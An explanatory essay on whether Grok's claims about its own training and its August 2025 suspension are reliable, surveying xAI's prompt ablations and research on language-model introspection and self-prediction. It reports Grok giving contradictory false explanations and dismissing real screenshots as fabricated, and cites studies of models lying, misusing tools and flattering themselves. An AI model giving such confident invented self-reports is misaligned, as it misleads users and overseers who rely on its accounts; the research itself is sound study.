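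On 11 August 2025, X suspended the @grok account for less than half an hour. The suspension was the platform's action, so Grok's weights could not have contained the reason, and as far as anyone has reported, neither did its prompt. Grok still offered explanations, and Gizmodo (2025) collected three incompatible answers: that X had suspended it for "inappropriate posts", that the cause was its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and that no suspension had taken place. Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots of the second answer. Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, found further variations, including a claim that mass reporting by users was probably responsible, and could not find the Gaza post that had supposedly led to the suspension. When shown screenshots of the suspended account, Grok called them fabricated.

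Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool*. He had an obvious interest in dismissing the explanation about Gaza. But Grok's answers contradicted one another, so most of them must have been false whatever the real reason was.

### How xAI looked for the cause of Grok's behavior

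xAI ran tests to find out why Grok had posted antisemitic content on 8 July 2025. Its explanation, copied in Willison (2025), describes "multiple ablations and experiments" on Grok's instructions. In an ablation, an engineer removes one part of a system and checks whether the behavior changes. If Grok gives an offensive answer with a certain line in its prompt and an ordinary one without it, and this holds over many repetitions, the engineer can conclude that the line contributes to the problem without relying on Grok's explanation.

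xAI identified three lines this way. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and the other two told it to match the tone of a post and to reply like a human. Willison had guessed from the published prompts that two different lines were responsible, including the one about media bias, which shows how easily even an expert can pick a plausible but wrong cause.

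Removing lines from a prompt can show which of them triggered a behavior, but not why the model was so susceptible to them. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a similar edit would not push other companies' models into racism, so the real fault might lie in how xAI had built and trained Grok.

A few days later, xAI found that Grok 4 was relying on hearsay about itself. When asked for its surname, it repeated a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI responded with a new instruction, quoted by Willison, that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. The instruction told Grok to avoid searching in these cases and to "trust your own knowledge and values".

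This shows that a Grok model would search for facts about itself and present what it found as its own identity, though it does not prove that the older model behind the reply of 1 May had done the same. The new instruction blocked one source of error but could not give the model knowledge it lacked. Grok can still invent an answer when a user asks about its training, if it does not search and has nothing relevant in its weights.

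### Quoting a chatbot about itself

The press has often treated Grok's accounts as statements from someone in a position to know. In January 2026, after users had got Grok to generate sexualized images of women and children, a Newsweek headline said that Grok "apologizes", and Reuters used the words "Grok says" for an explanation about lapses in safeguards. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* objected that a user had prompted the chatbot to write about the incident, and that nobody at xAI had apologized or explained anything. When Reuters contacted xAI, it got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." The article argued that such headlines let executives avoid questions while a chatbot appears to take responsibility.

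This criticism is right about who can speak for a company. But the article also argues that Grok cannot say or blame anything because it is not sentient, and sentience has little to do with whether Grok's statements are reliable. A thermometer isn't sentient, but its reading is useful because it depends on the temperature. Similarly, a statement by Grok about itself is useful to the extent that it depends on the fact it describes. The statement about South Africa apparently did, but the ones about the suspension did not.

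A chatbot's statement can be a useful lead for a reporter. Fortune took Grok's claim to xAI and asked who had the authority to give such an instruction. xAI did not answer immediately, but it admitted that evening that someone had changed the prompt. Another quick test is to ask Grok the same question several times in separate conversations, which in August would have exposed the problem within minutes. Consistent answers would prove less than inconsistent ones, since Grok could find the same article every time.

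Only the company can provide the records needed to check a lead properly. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta called for AI companies to publish their system prompts with their change histories, disclose manual adjustments made after training, and keep audit trails of what their models produce. She welcomed xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts but suspected that it might be "transparency theater". In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page still listed its collection of Grok prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025. Even a complete collection could not confirm a claim about training, such as Grok's of 1 May. That would require a record of the examples and ratings xAI used in fine-tuning.

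## What a language model can know about its own training

Whether Grok's reply of 1 May 2025 could have been more than hearsay depends on what a model can know about its training. A model can learn some facts about its training from text, such as a news article it finds in a search. Training also gives a model tendencies, such as a preference for risky bets, and it may be able to describe a tendency that no text has attributed to it. Someone at the company chose the training examples on some date and for some reason, but training does not normally leave a record in the weights of who ordered it or why. Similarly, a person may know that they are afraid of dogs without knowing that a dog bit them when they were two.

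### What counts as introspection

Introspection, in the sense relevant to Grok, is a self-report caused by the internal state it describes, and not only by text about the model. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of this kind, under which the report must be accurate and a causal process must link it to the state. In one of their two examples, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attributed this claim to imitation of human writers. In the other, they asked Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a low setting, Gemini correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent answers that its temperature was low. They counted this as minimal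 introspection because the temperature had shaped the text from which Gemini inferred it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like asking a patient whether they have a fever after showing them a thermometer that the doctor could read just as well. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and judge their own sampling temperature, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none of them did better than guessing.

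In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also requires more than an accurate report with a causal link to the model's state. The state must influence the report without passing through the model's own output, which rules out Gemini's temperature estimate, and the model must in some way register the state before putting it into words. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, concedes that the evidence for this last step is only indirect.

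Under the looser definition, Grok's reply would have been informative about its training if Grok had looked over its own answers and correctly inferred a political push. But anyone else could have made the same inference, so the reply would have deserved no more trust than an outside analyst's. Only a reply that met the stricter definitions would have had the special authority that readers gave Grok's.

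### Models that describe what they have learned

In the best known positive result, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior and then asked the models about it. The examples might show a model choosing a risky gamble over a safe one, but they contained no statement that the model was risk-seeking. The models still described themselves that way. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues ran three of Betley's experiments on open models, changing only one layer of each. They classified as self-aware all the answers from the risk-taking model and 85 percent of those from a model that had learned to write insecure code. For a model that had learned to coax a partner into saying a secret word in a game, they classified 56 or 66 percent of answers as self-aware,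 depending on the word.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested whether models could report the weights they had learned to give different factors in a choice. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature. The answers correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The original models scored 0.10 and -0.01, so general knowledge about such choices cannot explain the result. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

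Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model to make certain choices may, as a side effect, have taught it to describe itself as making them. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced almost the whole effect by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's activations (the values it computes as it processes text), which fits this explanation well. Perhaps a single shift toward "risky" changes both the model's choices and its self-description. The self-description would still be evidence about the training, because the model would not have given it without that training.

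Training does not always produce even this ability. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. Models of every size learned to choose according to the random preferences they were trained on, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, came to report those preferences accurately. At one point in its training, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Much later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The accurate reporters also used more of the same internal components for choosing and reporting, which suggests that the preference was driving the report. However, accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped on this measure, so it cannot yet show which group a single model belongs to.

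Lindsey's own experiment changed a model's internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that a word such as "dust" produces in Anthropic's Claude models, added this pattern while the model was answering an unrelated prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, before the word had appeared in its answer. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

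Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such a model is detecting a change to its activations. In Lindsey's design, the injection is the only unusual event, so a model could succeed just by noticing something unusual. They therefore added trials with nothing injected, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but they also reported many of these prompts as injections. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not tell these prompts from injections.

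Singh and colleagues also reexamined another kind of experiment, in which a model learns to predict labels calculated from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, so a model could succeed without access to its internal states. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. They could not test Claude's activations, and a general sense that something is unusual does not explain how Claude named the right concept.

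### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model can describe itself correctly without self-knowledge, because it resembles other models and knows a lot about them. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced a test to tell the two apart. They fine-tuned one model to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character, and fine-tuned another model on the same facts about the first. If training data were the only source of knowledge, the first model should have had no consistent advantage in predicting itself. But Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 to 36.6 percent.

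This advantage was limited. Before the special training, models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about its own behavior 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama's 76.5 percent of the time.

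*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior, on a much larger scale. It measured how often models gave in to pressure, lied, discriminated or misused tools in nine evaluations, and asked the models to predict these rates. When the models were given only a description of the situations, their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The newest and largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

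Most of these results are compatible. Betley and Plunkett tested strong, specific tendencies that were newly trained into a model, while Blandfort and Pawar tested ordinary behavior across many situations. Binder succeeded with short answers to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can work out such an answer internally when asked about it, but that no single run of the network contains the rate at which the model lies or gives in to pressure across hundreds of situations. Singh and Lindsey disagree more directly, because they explain the same pattern of answers in incompatible ways. Song and Comșa disagree mainly about which answers count as introspection.

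A political leaning is a pattern across many situations, so the results of Blandfort and Pawar should apply to most of what Grok says about its politics. Betley's more favorable results would apply if xAI had recently fine-tuned Grok heavily toward one political side and the tuning had worked.

### Grok's sentence, piece by piece

The claim that xAI tried to make Grok appeal to the right is about both what the company did and what it intended. No model in these experiments worked out who had fine-tuned it or what they wanted. Grok could have learned of a plan that the public had not seen if its fine-tuning examples stated their purpose, for instance because somebody had copied the instructions for reviewers into them. Nobody has reported this, whereas Musk's public complaints about Grok's politics were easy to find.

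Grok's claim that xAI tried "to train me" to appeal to the right requires Grok to know how xAI made the attempt. The experiments usually revealed the method to the model. One of Bozoukov and colleagues' questions begins "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way", so the model only has to describe the behavior. A model that notices it prefers risky bets has no obvious way to tell whether fine-tuning, pretraining or an instruction in its prompt is responsible, and these studies did not test whether it could.

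Betley's models could report the direction of a tendency they had acquired. "To appeal to the right" also contains a direction, but it describes what xAI intended, not how Grok behaved. If fine-tuning had made Grok more conservative, a similar self-report would have been that it leaned right. Grok instead called its answers neutral, and later wrote that they "often lean left". Outside tests had found roughly the same, so Grok described its leaning better than it explained where the leaning came from. Even so, it may only have been repeating what people had written about chatbots for years. Whether xAI wanted to "appeal" to anyone is again a question of motive.

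The last piece, "but my focus on truth", is the most flattering, and experiments give a reason to discount it on those grounds. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about harmful behavior, the models estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Training can also supply the flattering words directly. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which traces models' self-descriptions through their training data, argues that a model's denial of consciousness is not evidence if the model was trained to make it. The same applies when a developer trains or instructs a model to call itself truth-seeking, as xAI did in its published prompt. The word "but" also implies that the attempt failed because of Grok's commitment to truth. To know this, Grok would need to know how the same training would have affected a model without that commitment.

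### What a failed attempt would leave behind

Grok claimed that the training had not worked, which makes it harder to read its reply as introspection. The models in the positive experiments reported tendencies that training had given them. If xAI's attempt did not change Grok's behavior, Grok had no new tendency to report.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful on other subjects too, and then fine-tuned them again on correct material. They asked the models about their present character, not their past. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19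 after the correction. Most of the models also still behaved worse than they had at the start, so the final rating may have been higher than the original because of this remaining misbehavior rather than any memory of the harmful training.

Binder and colleagues found something similar when they changed the behavior of a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4 percent of the time and the old one 21.7 percent of the time. Its predictions had partly caught up with its new behavior, but that doesn't show it knew its behavior had changed.

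xAI may have moved Grok 3 part of the way to the right, since it was closer to the political center than most of its rivals. Fine-tuning can also alter a model's weights without obviously affecting the answers people notice, and a model could conceivably report such a change. Atkinson and colleagues' results count against this, since their Qwen model learned the behavior long before it could report it, although one of Google's Gemma models did not show the same delay. Even if Grok could detect that its views were moderate, it would have needed to know its earlier views to say that xAI had pushed it toward them.

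If xAI tried and failed to train Grok to appeal to the right, Grok could probably learn little about the attempt through introspection. It would still have plenty of news coverage to draw on, because journalists write about a company's failures at least as readily as its successes.

### How much the reply should change a reader's mind

Grok's reply can still count for something without being decisive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader who knows the public record is 70 percent confident that xAI tried to train Grok toward the right. Suppose also that Grok would give this reply 30 percent of the time if the training had happened and 25 percent of the time if it had not. With T for the training and R for the reply, Bayes' theorem gives

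P(T | R) = (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30) = 0.21 / 0.285 ≈ 0.74.

The reader's confidence should rise from 70 to about 74 percent. To reach 90 percent, Grok would have to be nearly four times as likely to give the reply if the training had happened as if it hadn't. How sure Grok sounds matters only if it tends to sound surer when the claim is true.

Asking Grok a thousand times would show only how often the actual Grok gives this reply, but the calculation also requires the rate for a Grok with the opposite history. Nobody knows the real value of either rate in the example, and a good test would have to measure both.

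### A test that could separate the two views

Researchers could run part of the test with access only to the model that answered in May 2025, if xAI has kept it. They would ask it about its training in many separate conversations, with search off and no system prompt. They would use the original question, a neutral one about whether xAI had tried to change its politics, and an opposite one, such as why progressives like its answers less as it gets smarter. If Grok answered the opposite question by writing that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the left, the question's wording would be producing the claim.

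Even neutrally worded questions may affect the model. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found in *Don't Ask* that asking a model to rate its own state shifted the internal activity used to measure that state. Repeating the questions without the formatting that marks a reply as the assistant's would also help. *Who Put the I in AI?* reports that most trained self-description disappears when tuned models run without that formatting.

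Researchers would ask Grok and other companies' models the same questions about Grok, giving them all access to the same news articles. If the other models were just as likely to say that xAI had tried to train Grok to appeal to the right, Grok's answer would show no special knowledge. The most useful questions would be about details that never became public, such as which political subjects took up most of xAI's fine-tuning examples. Researchers could then check the answers against xAI's training records. If Grok answered these questions more accurately than the other models, it would have a source of information they lacked, and researchers could use the records to check whether the examples had stated those details explicitly.

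xAI could go further and measure the two missing rates. It would take a copy of Grok from before any political fine-tuning and train one version on the political examples and another on neutral ones. To detect a difference as small as 30 against 25 percent, it would need about 1,250 answers from each version (for an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level). A third version, trained to the right and then back until its answers matched the original's, would test whether a failed attempt leaves anything to report.

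*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer tool, a small add-on to a model's weights, that might draw out knowledge that ordinary questions miss. The tool's developers fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different known behaviors, trained a single add-on to make all of them describe what they had learned, and tested it on copies that had not been used to train it. With access to Grok's weights, researchers could build one for Grok. It might reveal a political tendency that Grok does not normally mention, but researchers would still need xAI's staff or records to find out whether the company had meant to please conservatives.
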